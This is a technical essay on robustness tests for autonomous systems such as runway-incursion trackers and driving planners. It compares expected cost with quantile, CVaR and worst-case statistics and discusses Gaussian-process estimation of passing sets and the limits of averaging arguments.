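# Expected cost as a robustness criterion, and what changes under other statistics

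## The parts of a robustness test

A robustness test measures how well a system keeps working when its inputs change. Engineers run such tests on image classifiers, self-driving cars, aircraft warning systems and other software used in conditions its designers do not control. The tester applies a known change to many inputs, such as darkening every photograph, and scores how badly the system does on each one. The scores are then combined into one number, and the system passes for that amount of change if the number is below a limit. The number is usually the expected value, which is the average score over all the inputs that might turn up. It could also be the share of inputs on which the system fails, the average over the worst few per cent, or the worst single score. The choice can change which of two systems looks more robust, and it changes how much testing is needed.

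*System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives a compact robustness test for autonomous systems made of several modules in a row. The test uses the expected value. The paper mentions that other statistics could replace it and might need a different method of calculation, but does not develop the point. Looking at each part of the test separately helps show what a different statistic would change.

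### Six parts and a passing set

The input distribution D is the probability distribution of inputs x before anyone alters them. For a system that tracks a runway using an aircraft's camera, x is a set of images from one landing, and D describes which landings occur and how often. Nobody knows D exactly, so the tester treats a dataset as a sample from it.

The perturbation p_ε is a known function that changes each input x to p_ε(x), and the parameter ε sets the kind and amount of change. To change an image's brightness, for example, Deglurkar and colleagues add ε to every pixel value and limit the result to between 0 and 255, the usual range for colour images. With ε = 40, a pixel value of 100 becomes 140 and a value of 230 becomes 255. Negative values of ε darken the image.

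The cap on pixel values matters because once a bright region has turned uniformly white, no detector can recover the differences inside it. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) tests only darker images for this reason, and darkens them by multiplying pixel values by 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4, which keeps every value within the scale. Subtracting a constant can still lose detail, since at ε = −40 every pixel below 40 becomes black. A claim of robustness to darkening therefore means little unless it specifies p_ε.

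The system f takes the altered input and produces an output. It may contain a detector, a tracker and a planner, but the test treats it as a black box. Deglurkar and colleagues assume that f is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output and all the randomness in the result comes from x.

The cost C scores the output, with higher numbers for worse results. It can be as crude as 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, or graded. For a car, one of the costs in the same paper is the negative of the smallest distance to any other road user, so a closer pass gets a higher cost.

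That leaves the statistic R and the threshold c. At any one value of ε the costs over all inputs form a distribution. R turns this distribution into one number, and the designer picks the value c that the number must stay below. The passing set S collects every ε at which it does:

S = { ε : R[ C(f(p_ε(x))) ] < c }, with x drawn from D.

When R is the expectation, S is the set that Deglurkar and colleagues define. It is called a sub-level set because it contains the points at which a function lies below a given level. The robustness metric is the share of the examined range of ε that S covers. If ε consists of two numbers, such as an error in acceleration and an error in steering rate, S is a region of the plane and its size is an area.

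### What is random and what stays fixed

In this formula, x is random and ε is fixed. The tester picks one value of ε, applies it to every input in the sample, runs the system, collects the costs, computes R and compares it with c, then repeats the process for another ε. R therefore summarises the costs across inputs at a single ε. An average cost of 0.3 at ε = 40 is the average over images that have all been brightened by 40 units. "The worst 5 per cent" at ε = 40 means the worst 5 per cent of images under that one shift in brightness, not the most harmful 5 per cent of brightness shifts.

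Other frameworks treat the perturbation as random. *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models* (Schwerdtner, Greßner et al., 2020), for example, averages over inputs and randomly drawn perturbations together. In the test described here, variation in ε enters only at the end, through the size of S.

### What the size of the set measures

A simpler test would compare systems at a single ε, but the result may not hold at another ε. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows that the choice of perturbation threshold can heavily bias such comparisons. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, plot the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right as the allowed perturbation grows. The curves of two classifiers can cross, so which one ranks higher can depend on the ε chosen. Measuring a whole set of ε avoids relying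 on one value, but it involves choices of its own.

One part of a robustness test is the range of shifts the tester examines. Suppose a system passes for brightness shifts from −30 to +50, and the metric is the share of the tested range that it passes. If the tester examined shifts from −100 to +100, the metric is 80/200, or 40 per cent. If the tester examined −50 to +50, it is 80 per cent, although the system is the same. A system that passes everywhere in the range scores 100 per cent, and the metric doesn't show how far beyond the range it would still pass. Two of the five driving designs that Deglurkar and colleagues compared reached 100 per cent on one of their costs. Scores are comparable only between systems tested over the same range. Scionis and colleagues likewise compute the areas under their curves up to one common limit for all classifiers.

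The metric also weights every ε equally, since it equals the probability that a value of ε drawn uniformly from the range lands in S. A slight darkening that happens every evening counts as much as a glare that happens once a year. *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness* (Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen, 2021) makes the weighting explicit by computing a score for each perturbation setting and averaging the scores using a probability density over the settings. Similarly, a tester who knew how often each brightness shift occurs could report the probability of the passing set S under the corresponding density. A uniform density would give the original metric.

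The result of equal weighting can also depend heavily on the units of ε. In *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026) test visual SLAM software, which tracks a camera's position from its images. They turned a daytime driving sequence into night, added fog, and looked for the visibility at which one program first failed, meaning that its position error exceeded 1.5 metres. Within a range of 10 to 200 metres of visibility, the program passed at 24 metres with an error of 0.304 metres and failed at 21 metres with an error of 28.255 metres. If it passes at every visibility above 24 metres, the passing set covers about 93 per cent of the range. But the fog model converts visibility V into a density of 3.912/V, and a tester could just as well have used that density as ε. The passing set would then cover about 39 per cent of the same range of fog.

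Hefny and colleagues report the boundary of the passing set rather than its size. Their procedure repeatedly halves the interval between a passing and a failing value until it is narrow enough. This took 8 runs, while a step-by-step sweep would have taken 37. The method relies on the assumption that once the system fails, it will keep failing as conditions get worse. That is often reasonable, but in their experiments the average time the software could follow a visual feature sometimes rose as they added dirt to the lens. The passing set may therefore have gaps, which a measure of its size would account for.

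A more distantly related measure, very common in work on classifiers, starts from the single input. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) finds the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer for each input, and defines robustness as the average of these sizes over all inputs. This measure searches over perturbations first and then averages, while the passing-set metric does the reverse, so the two can give different results. Suppose a classifier first misclassifies five photographs at brightness shifts of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 200, and continues to misclassify each one at larger shifts. The average smallest harmful shift is 60. For the passing-set metric, suppose each misclassification scores 1, the statistic is the mean, and c is 0.5. At a shift just under 30, the classifier misclassifies two of the five photographs and passes;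 at 30 it misclassifies three and fails, so the passing set ends at 30. If the last photograph had first been misclassified at 100 instead of 200, the average would have dropped to 40, but the passing set would have stayed the same.

Schwerdtner and colleagues object that the average smallest perturbation ignores how bad the resulting error is and how likely the perturbation is to occur. The passing set accounts for severity through C, since a graded cost distinguishes a harmless slip from a crash. It accounts for likelihood only if the tester replaces the uniform weighting with a density like the one Tibo and colleagues use.

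### Five statistics on one list of costs

Everything so far works with any R. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) calls any rule that maps a random cost to a single number a risk metric. It associates the expected cost with indifference to risk and the worst case with extreme risk aversion, and places a range of other rules between them.

Suppose a tracker processes ten images, all brightened by the same ε, and the cost is the error in metres of the position it reports. From lowest to highest, the costs are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 4, 6 and 10. Five statistics of these costs follow, with a failure limit of 3 metres and a tail fraction α of 0.2, so the tail is the worst fifth of the outcomes.

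| Statistic | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | the average of all costs | 2.4 m |
| Failure probability | the share of costs above the stated limit | 0.3 |
| Quantile, or value-at-risk (VaR) | the smallest cost that at most a share α of outcomes exceed | 4 m |
| Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) | the average over the worst share α of outcomes | 8 m |
| Maximum | the largest cost | 10 m |

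The quantile is 4, because two of the ten costs exceed 4, which is the permitted fifth, while three exceed 2, which is too many. If the largest error were 1,000 metres instead of 10, the quantile would stay at 4 and the failure probability at 0.3, but the other three statistics would rise sharply.

Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024) note in *Risk-Aware Robotics* that a failure probability is itself an expectation. It is the mean after each cost is replaced by 1 if it exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. It is also the only entry in the table that does not have the unit of the cost. For the mean or the maximum, c is a number of metres. For the failure probability, c is a probability, and the tester must also choose the failure limit. A tester who changes R but keeps the same c has changed the requirement, perhaps without noticing.

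For lists like the one above, CVaR is a weighted average, as *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) explains. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) gives the weights for the lower tail, where low values are the bad ones, and by symmetry the same rule applies to costs. Each outcome wholly inside the tail counts in full, and the outcome on its edge counts only for the part that fits. With α = 0.25, the tail holds two and a half of the ten costs, so CVaR is (10 + 6 + half of 4)/2.5 = 7.2 metres. Many texts, including the opening of *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026), instead define CVaR as the average of all costs at or above the quantile. That definition is sound for continuous distributions, but for the worst fifth of this list it would give (4 + 6 + 10)/3, or about 6.7, because it includes three costs when the worst fifth holds only two.

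A formula due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, which *An Operator Splitting Method for Large-Scale CVaR-Constrained Quadratic Programs* (2025) gives for finite samples, does this bookkeeping by itself. For m costs z₁, …, z_m it reads

CVaR_α = the minimum over t of { t + (1/(αm)) · Σ max(zᵢ − t, 0) }.

With t = 4 and α = 0.2, only the costs 6 and 10 contribute to the sum. They exceed t by 2 and 6, so the result is 4 + 8/2 = 8 metres, and no other t gives a lower value. The same paper labels the level by the share of outcomes outside the tail, so its level 0.8 is α = 0.2 here. Both conventions are common, and a "95 per cent CVaR" usually means the average over the worst 5 per cent.

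Akella and colleagues point out that CVaR approaches the mean as the tail fraction α grows to include every outcome, and approaches the worst case as α shrinks to zero. On the ten costs, CVaR is 2.4 at α = 1 and already 10 at α = 0.1. That 10 is only the largest error in a sample of ten images, and the worst case over all of D may be far higher.

### Two designs

The example below uses simple invented numbers to make the same comparison under each of these statistics. The perturbation parameter ε runs from 0 to 10, where 0 means no change to the input, and the threshold c is 0.5.

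Design A has a cost of 0.1ε on every input, which is 0.4 at ε = 4 and 1 at ε = 10. Because the costs at any given ε are the same for every input, their mean, quantile, CVaR and maximum are equal.

Design B has a cost of 10 on an input with probability ε/200, and a cost of 0 otherwise. The cost is 10 on 2 inputs in 100 at ε = 4, and on 5 in 100 at ε = 10. A larger ε makes this cost more frequent but does not increase its size.

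## Computing the metric when the statistic is an expectation

The expected cost of design A is 0.1ε, which stays below the threshold of 0.5 until ε reaches 5. The expected cost of design B is 10 × ε/200, or 0.05ε, which stays below 0.5 until ε reaches 10. Design A passes on half of the range and design B on nearly all of it. Design B is twice as robust by expected cost, although a few of its inputs cost 10.

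The calculation took only two lines because the example gives an exact formula for how the costs depend on ε. Nobody has such a formula for a real system, so the tester has to estimate each average from a sample of runs, which takes time and leaves some sampling error. Deglurkar and colleagues run the system at a few values of ε and use a statistical model to estimate the average cost at other values. Their first version, presented at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control in 2024, used perturbations that add an error to the input and gave robustness results only for driving. An extended version from January 2026 allows any function p_ε and adds robustness results for an aircraft warning system.

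### From a few averages to a curve

Write F(ε) for the true expected cost at ε. The tester draws N inputs x₁, …, x_N, applies the same ε to all of them, and takes the sample mean:

F̂(ε) = (1/N) · Σ C(f(p_ε(xⱼ))).

If the costs have standard deviation s, the typical error of this mean is s/√N, so halving the error takes four times as many inputs. Estimating the mean at M values of ε takes M × N runs, which account for most of the computing time.

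The result is M noisy points on an unknown curve. Deglurkar and colleagues estimate the rest of the curve by fitting a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Shekhar and Javidi (2019), in *Multiscale Gaussian Process Level Set Estimation*, define it as a collection of random variables of which any finite number are jointly Gaussian. Here the variables are the values of F at different ε. Before any runs, the tester chooses a mean function, which is a first guess at the curve, and a kernel k, which gives the covariance between the values of F at two points. The kernel usually makes this covariance large for neighbouring points and small for distant ones, so an observation at one ε changes the prediction nearby but has little effect far away.

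With a single observation y at ε, the updated prediction at another point ε′ is

mean: m + [k(ε′, ε) / (k(ε, ε) + τ²)] · (y − m)

variance: k(ε′, ε′) − k(ε′, ε)² / (k(ε, ε) + τ²),

where m is the prior mean, assumed here to be the same everywhere, and τ² is the variance of the error in y. With several observations the formulas keep this form, with matrices in place of the single numbers.

Suppose a tester expects a mean cost of 0.5 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and then measures 0.3 at ε = 40 with a standard error of about 0.1. The prior variance is 0.04 and the error variance is 0.01, so the measurement gets a weight of 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. The prediction at ε = 40 moves from 0.5 to 0.34, and its standard deviation falls from 0.2 to 0.09. If the kernel gives F(40) and F(60) a correlation of 0.5, the prediction at ε = 60 also moves, to 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.18, even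 though the tester has not run the system there.

### Which values of ε go into the set

The model gives a mean μ(ε) and a standard deviation σ(ε) for F at every ε. Deglurkar and colleagues include ε in the passing set if the model gives a probability above γ that F(ε) is below c, and they use γ = 0.9. Since the model's distribution at each point is Gaussian, the condition amounts to

μ(ε) + β·σ(ε) < c,

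with β ≈ 1.28 for γ = 0.9. The rule follows one that Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, applied to a probability of failure.

In the invented example with c = 0.5, the left-hand side at ε = 40 is 0.34 + 1.28 × 0.09, or about 0.45, so ε = 40 is included. At ε = 60 the left-hand side is about 0.65, so ε = 60 is excluded, even though the predicted mean of 0.42 is below the threshold.

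The rule is deliberately cautious. Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) prove in *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes* that a rule of this kind minimises the expected error when wrongly including a point has weight γ and wrongly excluding one has weight 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9, wrongly including a point counts nine times as much as wrongly excluding one. As a result, the size of the estimated set depends partly on the amount of testing. If two systems are equally robust, the one with fewer or noisier runs will tend to have a larger σ(ε) and therefore a smaller estimated set.

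The prior can also bias the result in the opposite direction. In their driving study, Deglurkar and colleagues set the prior mean to 0 and one of the thresholds to 0.05. If the prior standard deviation had been below about 0.039, every ε would have satisfied the rule before the first run. The tester's prior therefore has to be wide enough that the outcome depends on the data.

The tester turns the set into a number by laying a grid over the range of ε, checking the rule at each point and dividing the number of passing points by the total. This step needs only the fitted model, so a fine grid takes little compute in one or two dimensions. In the driving study, the grid had steps of 0.02 in one direction and 0.015 in the other, for a total of about 210,000 points. A third parameter with 400 values would raise that to 84 million. Shekhar and Javidi point out that the computation required by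 the earlier algorithms grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Their own method divides the range into cells and splits them finely only near the boundary of the set.

### Choosing the next value of ε to test

If each average takes a quarter of an hour, the choice of which ε to test next matters. An acquisition function uses the current model to score how useful a test at each candidate ε would be, and the tester runs the system at the candidate with the highest score.

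There are several ways to define "useful". Shekhar and Javidi trace this line of work to a 2006 comparison by Bryan and colleagues, in which the best rule was the "straddle" heuristic. It favours points where the prediction is uncertain and close to the threshold. Deglurkar and colleagues use Maximum Improvement in Level-set Estimation (MILE), a function from Zanette and colleagues designed to enlarge the set directly. For each candidate, it counts how many grid points would satisfy the inclusion rule after each possible result of a test there. The score is the average of these counts, weighted by how likely each result is under the current model, minus the present count.

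Zanette and colleagues derive an exact formula for this, so it doesn't require a simulation for every candidate. The variance after a new test depends only on where the test is done, and the new mean is a linear function of the result. For each grid point, one can therefore calculate which results would bring it into the set and how probable they are.

In the example above, a test at ε = 60 with the same measurement error would bring that point into the set with a probability of about 0.42. For a test at a distant ε, where the prediction is still 0.5 give or take 0.2, the probability of bringing in its own point would be about 0.26. The full score adds up such probabilities over the whole grid, but this difference helps explain why MILE tends to work outwards from an area that already passes. Zanette and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments, where the straddle heuristic spread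 its early tests much more widely. They recommend MILE for very small budgets, when the tester can't run enough tests to model the whole curve well.

MILE can also get stuck. If the prior already classifies every point as passing, no test can enlarge the passing set, and MILE may keep sampling points that leave it unchanged. Zanette and colleagues propose a robust version that adds a small bonus for uncertainty, so that the search eventually moves on. On a standard test function with a grid of 30 × 30 points, with each search repeated 25 times, the robust version did better than the original, by the widest margin when the noise was large and the model underestimated it. Deglurkar and colleagues used MILE only for driving, and only after 15 randomly chosen tests, which lowers the risk of a bad start.

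### What the 0.9 means

The confidence level of 0.9 means that, given the runs and the assumptions of the model, the average cost F(ε) lies below c with probability at least 0.9. It does not mean that the system works on 90 per cent of inputs, and it does not describe how the costs are spread around the average.

In design B at ε = 4, 2 inputs in 100 cost 10 and the rest cost nothing, so the true mean is 0.2. With 10,000 inputs, the sample mean has a typical error of only 0.014, and a tester could be more than 99.9 per cent confident that the mean is below the threshold of 0.5. Yet 2 inputs in 100 would still cost twenty times that threshold. Further testing would make the tester surer of the mean without reducing the cost of those inputs, and raising γ to 0.99 would only require stronger evidence about the same mean.

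The 0.9 also applies to each ε separately, so it is not a 90 per cent confidence level for the reported size of the set. Its accuracy depends on the kernel, the prior mean and the assumed error.

### Runway incursion detection

The first of the two case studies concerns a system that warns pilots during landing if there are vehicles on the runway. A neural network detects vehicles in camera images and gives each detection a confidence score. A tracker then links detections over time and decides whether an object is there. Deglurkar and colleagues kept the detector fixed and compared four trackers. The baseline tracker ignores the confidence scores. The Naive tracker uses only the latest score, while the Regression and Histogram trackers use the mean and variance of the scores over a sliding window.

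Here ε is the brightness shift described earlier. The experiment used 11 values of ε, with 15 test conditions drawn at each. A test condition is one landing scenario, and all four trackers ran on every one, for a total of 165 runs per tracker. Each landing lasts less than five minutes, but the software that runs the system adds a lot of overhead. MILE was not needed because there was only one parameter to cover.

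The paper's other analysis, of a limit on the probability of a high cost, used 12 test conditions. If the 15 draws came from the same 12, at least three were repeats, and repeats add no information about a deterministic system.

The study used three costs. The miss rate measures how often the tracker overlooks a real object, and the false positive rate measures how often it tracks an object that does not exist. The third, multiple object tracking precision (MOTP), here measures position error, so lower is better. The thresholds were 0.45, 0.11 and 0.39.

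| Tracker | Set size: miss rate | Set size: false positives | Set size: MOTP | Cost at ε = 0: miss rate | Cost at ε = 0: false positives | Cost at ε = 0: MOTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.927 | 0.798 | 0.0 | 0.217 | 0.048 | 0.395 |
| Naive | 0.218 | 0.0 | 0.315 | 0.286 | 0.032 | 0.379 |
| Regression | 0.774 | 0.556 | 0.218 | 0.227 | 0.075 | 0.398 |
| Histogram | 0.823 | 0.169 | 0.185 | 0.204 | 0.079 | 0.395 |

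On unaltered images the Histogram tracker misses the fewest objects, with a miss rate of 0.204 against 0.217 for the baseline, but the baseline has the largest passing set, 0.927 against 0.823. Deglurkar and colleagues suggest that a change in brightness makes the detector miss real vehicles or report false ones, and that no tracker can do much to correct these errors, however well it uses the confidence scores.

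That ranking is less certain than the three decimal places suggest. The two set sizes differ by about a tenth of the range. Eleven evenly spaced values of ε would also be a tenth of the range apart, so the difference could result from how the model interpolates between two neighbouring tests. The paper also notes that the data points for these two trackers tend to lie close together. The gap of 0.218 between the baseline and the Naive tracker is much harder to attribute to interpolation.

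The Naive tracker has the lowest false positive cost of all on unaltered images, 0.032, far below the threshold of 0.11, yet its passing set is empty. The paper does not explain this. The cause may be the cautious inclusion rule. If the model's mean at ε = 0 were also 0.032, a standard deviation above about 0.06 would be enough to exclude ε = 0. Or the fitted curve may run well above the measured value, since the paper uses specific quadratic functions as prior means. In either case, the empty set does not show that the Naive tracker produces too many false positives at every brightness.

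For MOTP, the threshold falls among four almost identical costs, which range from 0.379 to 0.398, so a slightly higher threshold could change the set sizes a great deal. The baseline and Histogram trackers have the same cost at ε = 0, but their set sizes are 0.0 and 0.185, respectively. Both trackers and the Regression tracker exceed the threshold on unaltered images, so the Regression and Histogram set sizes come from nonzero brightness shifts. The metric counts all passing values of ε and does not require the system to pass at ε = 0.

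### Autonomous driving

The driving system predicts where a nearby vehicle will go, plans a path and refines it. The perturbation changes the last step of that vehicle's recorded motion by an acceleration error between −5 and 5 and a steering-rate error between −π and π.

Deglurkar and colleagues tested 35 values of ε, 15 chosen at random and 20 by MILE. The average at each value used 12,452 data points from nuScenes, a dataset of real driving scenes, and took about 15 minutes, so all 35 took roughly nine hours. Running the system at every point of the final grid would have taken about six years.

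The predictor produces several possible futures for the other vehicle, each with a probability and a spread. These give two measures of uncertainty: the spread of the most likely future, and how evenly the probability is split among the futures. Each measure is used with each of two planners. The agent-avoiding planner puts more weight on avoiding collisions as uncertainty rises. The lane-keeping planner uses uncertainty to balance staying in lane against avoiding collisions and reaching the goal. These four combinations, plus a baseline that uses no uncertainty, make five designs.

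Each of the five designs has two costs. The holistic cost combines collision risk, progress towards the goal, lane position and control effort. The safety cost is based on the smallest distance to any other road user. Both are relative to a version of the system that knows the other vehicle's true future, so a negative cost means the design did better than that version. The thresholds were 0.05 and 0.02.

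| Design | Holistic: set size | Holistic: cost at ε = 0 | Safety: set size | Safety: cost at ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.092 | 0.0144 | 0.036 | 0.0046 |
| Agent-avoiding, spread | 0.0 | −0.0076 | 0.036 | 0.0038 |
| Agent-avoiding, split | 0.084 | 0.0290 | 0.073 | −0.0263 |
| Lane-keeping, spread | 1.0 | −0.0049 | 0.0 | 0.0777 |
| Lane-keeping, split | 1.0 | −0.0019 | 0.0 | 0.0828 |

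The two lane-keeping designs get the highest possible score on one cost and the lowest on the other. Their planning formula largely explains why. It multiplies the collision and goal terms by the uncertainty σ, which lies between 0 and 1, and the lane and control terms by 1/(1 − σ). Relative to staying in lane, avoiding a collision therefore has a weight of σ(1 − σ), which is at most a quarter, whereas the two have equal weight in the baseline. A planner that gives collisions so little weight will hardly react when someone corrupts the data about the other vehicle, which fits the score of 1.0 on holistic cost. It will also drive too close to other vehicles, and both designs fail the safety threshold even with no perturbation.

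So a large passing set can mean that a system handles bad inputs well, or that it makes little use of those inputs. A designer can tell which is true only from the second cost. The paper interprets the holistic result more favourably, as a sign that keeping to the lane is a good fallback when input errors are large.

On safety, the best design is the agent-avoiding planner with the split measure. It passes on only 7.3 per cent of the range, twice the baseline's share, and also has the best safety cost at ε = 0. The sets for the holistic cost lie mostly where the steering-rate error is negative. Deglurkar and colleagues investigated why and found that the predictor was more accurate for negative errors, perhaps because of a bias in its training data. Negative errors also tended to move the other vehicle's predicted path out of the way of the planned one.

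### Which steps need the statistic to be a mean

Much of the procedure would work for any statistic. The inclusion rule and the grid count use only the model's mean and standard deviation at each ε. MILE also uses the model's covariances between points and the variance of the measurement error, but it does not depend on what the fitted curve represents. These steps would run unchanged if a tester could supply an estimate of a quantile at each ε and a realistic size for its error, but the difficulties are in the earlier steps that produce those inputs.

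A statistic other than the expectation needs an estimator other than the sample mean. The choice of statistic also affects how to compute relative costs, which the driving study uses. With a mean, the tester gets the same result by subtracting the reference cost in each scenario or by subtracting the average reference cost at the end. For most other statistics, the two methods give different results in general. Suppose a system has costs of 5 and 3 in two scenarios, and the reference version has costs of 5 and 0. The mean difference is 1.5 either way, but the largest difference is 3, while the difference between the largest costs is 0.

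Averaging also makes the curve smooth enough for a Gaussian process to model. When a classifier's cost is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the cost on one photograph jumps at the brightness where the answer becomes wrong. Different photographs jump at different values of ε, so their average rises in many small steps, which a smooth curve can approximate. The maximum jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the classifier gets one photograph wrong, and a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel will blur that jump over a range of ε.

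Finally, the model assumes that the error in each observation is Gaussian. For an average over many inputs, the central limit theorem makes this reasonable as long as the costs have a finite variance, so the assumption is safer with 12,452 data points than with 15 landings. *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation* (Lyu, Binois and Ludkovski, 2020) studies alternatives for heavy-tailed noise, where extreme values are more common than under a Gaussian distribution. One alternative is to model the error with a Student-t distribution, which makes the fitted curve less sensitive to outliers. This needs care in a robustness test, because an outlier may be a crash that ought to raise the average.

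Another of Lyu and colleagues' alternatives models only whether each observation lies above or below the threshold. They justify it by assuming that the noise is symmetric, so that the mean is above the threshold exactly when more than half of the observations are. Costs in a robustness test are often far from symmetric. For design B at ε = 4, 98 per cent of individual costs are below 0.5, and that would still be true if the rare cost were 1,000 instead of 10, which would raise the mean to 20. A tester who applied this method to single runs would be estimating where the median cost is below the threshold.

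## Reasons for using expected cost, and their limits

Expected cost ranks design B above design A, even though only B sometimes has a cost of 10. A tester who accepts that ranking should have a reason for averaging. Deglurkar and colleagues don't give one. They also don't compare expected cost with the criterion in their other analysis, which limits the probability of a high cost.

Majumdar and Pavone think the habit of using expected cost is widespread in robotics. They write that it is "rarely well justified beyond the mathematical convenience it affords" where risk matters. They ask whether a passenger would be happy to ride in a self-driving car after being told that, on average, it doesn't crash. Statistics and decision theory offer better arguments for expected cost than convenience, but these depend on conditions that many safety tests don't meet.

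### Estimating a mean from a sample

The sample mean is an unbiased estimate of the expected cost, so the means of many independent samples would average out to F(ε). This holds for any sample size N and any distribution of costs whose expectation exists. The sample maximum is generally biased, because it can fall below the largest cost in D but never exceed it. For large N, the error of the sample mean is also roughly Gaussian, as the surrogate model assumes.

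An unbiased estimate can still be far off every time. Suppose testers run design B at ε = 4, where the true mean is 0.2, on 15 inputs, the number of test conditions that the runway study used at each brightness. About 74 per cent of such samples contain none of the costly inputs and have a mean of 0. About 23 per cent contain exactly one and have a mean of 0.67, which is above the threshold. No sample of 15 can have a mean between 0 and 0.67.

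The error bars are even less reliable than the estimate. A tester usually calculates the standard error from the spread of the sampled costs, but in 74 samples out of 100 every cost is zero, so the tester would report a mean cost of zero with a standard error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes a related problem in tests of language models. Error bars based on the central limit theorem work well on benchmarks with thousands of questions, but are usually much too small on those with fewer than a few hundred.

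The number of costly inputs in a sample matters as well as its size, so the driving study's 12,452 data points may be less safe than they seem by that standard. If design B's rare cost were 1,000 instead of 10 and occurred a hundredth as often, on 2 inputs in 10,000 at ε = 4, the expected cost would still be 0.2. A sample of 12,452 inputs would then contain two or three of the costly ones on average, and about one such sample in twelve would contain none.

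In theory, a heavy tail can make the expected cost infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) gives the classic example, the St. Petersburg game. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the payoff is 2ⁿ if that happens on flip n. If we treat the payoff as a cost, each n adds 1 to the expected cost, because a cost of 2ⁿ has probability 1/2ⁿ. Since n has no upper limit, the sum is infinite.

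Real costs have a ceiling, so in practice the expected cost exists, but the ceiling can determine its value. If the cost in this game can't exceed 1,024, the expected cost is 11. If it can't exceed 1,048,576, the expected cost is 21. Raising the ceiling changes the cost of fewer than one game in a thousand, yet it nearly doubles the mean.

Majumdar and Pavone accept expected cost in applications where the distribution of costs is known not to have a long tail. This condition is sensible, but testing alone can rarely confirm it, because a sample that misses the rare high costs looks the same as one from a system that has none. The tester needs another reason to rule them out, such as a physical limit on how much damage the system can do.

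### When costs add up over many uses

Someone who bears the cost of every outcome cares about the total, and over many uses the average determines the total. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the mathematical basis for this argument. By the law of large numbers, the average result of many independent, identical trials is overwhelmingly likely to be close to the expected value of one trial.

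Suppose an operator will run the system on a million independent inputs at ε = 4. Design A will cost 400,000 in total. Design B will cost about 200,000, with a standard deviation of 1,400, so its total will almost certainly be within 3 per cent of 200,000. This operator has little reason to care that design B's costs come in lumps of 10.

Majumdar and Pavone imagine a similar payment, a deposit that a certification agency requires from a robot's owner to cover future damage. An agency that is indifferent to risk asks for the expected cost. For one input under design B, a deposit of 0.2 falls 9.8 short in 2 cases out of 100. For a million independent inputs, a deposit of 0.205 per input is almost always enough.

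The encyclopedia entry lists three objections to this long-run argument. The first is that people face many important decisions only once or a few times, so it's unclear why the average over endless repetitions should matter to them. The second is that the laws of large numbers make a typical average very probable but don't guarantee it. The third, which is about independence, is probably the most serious for an engineer.

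Inputs are often not independent. Suppose the million inputs are frames from 10,000 landings, with 100 frames each, and under design B all the frames of a landing fail together. The expected total is still 200,000, but the standard deviation rises from 1,400 to 14,000. In the extreme case, there is a 2 per cent chance that one software fault makes every input fail. The total is then either zero or 10 million, although the expected total is still 200,000.

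The argument also assumes that a cost matters equally regardless of what happened before it. This fails when a loss is irreversible. Suppose the cost of 10 stands for the loss of the only aircraft. At ε = 4, design B has about a 13 per cent chance of getting through 100 independent inputs without that loss. After the loss there are no more landings, so later zero costs cannot bring the average down.

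In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over a long period matters. That period has to be much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain the AI system. Low stakes therefore require both that each loss is small and that people can correct the system before the losses add up.

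Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the largest difference that one decision can make, k the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the system's total shortfall, compared with a system that always does what people want, from growing faster than ρk√T. The average shortfall per decision is then at most proportional to ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows.

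With k = 1,000 and T = 100 million, and ignoring a constant factor, the bound is 0.1ρ per decision. If the worst decision has a cost of 0.01, the bound is 0.001 per decision, which hardly matters. If the worst decision has a cost of 10,000, the bound is 1,000 per decision, which is useless as a guarantee. Christiano notes that the mathematics supports such a bound only for convex loss functions, but he expects something similar for neural networks on informal grounds.

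A robustness test measures a fixed system, so nobody retrains the system during the test. But the distinction still helps a tester decide whether an average is enough. A runway tracker that loses a vehicle for one frame and finds it again has done little harm, so it is reasonable to limit the average number of such lapses. A tracker that misses a vehicle until touchdown may have contributed to a collision, and by then it's too late to correct the software. The miss rate in the runway study averages over both kinds of error.

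Even low stakes don't guarantee safety. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate in a thousand small steps if people don't understand what each step does. The equivalent in a robustness test is a harm that the cost function leaves out. Averaging doesn't cause that omission, but it can't reveal it either.

### When the cost measures how bad an outcome is

Another argument for using the expectation does not rely on repeated trials. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published it in 1944 for choices between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with their probabilities. A system under test is a lottery in this sense because it produces each cost with some probability.

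They assume that a person's preferences obey four rules. The person can compare any two lotteries. If the person prefers lottery A to B and B to C, then the person also prefers A to C. In that case, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Finally, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two is better, a rule called independence. From these rules they prove that there is a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

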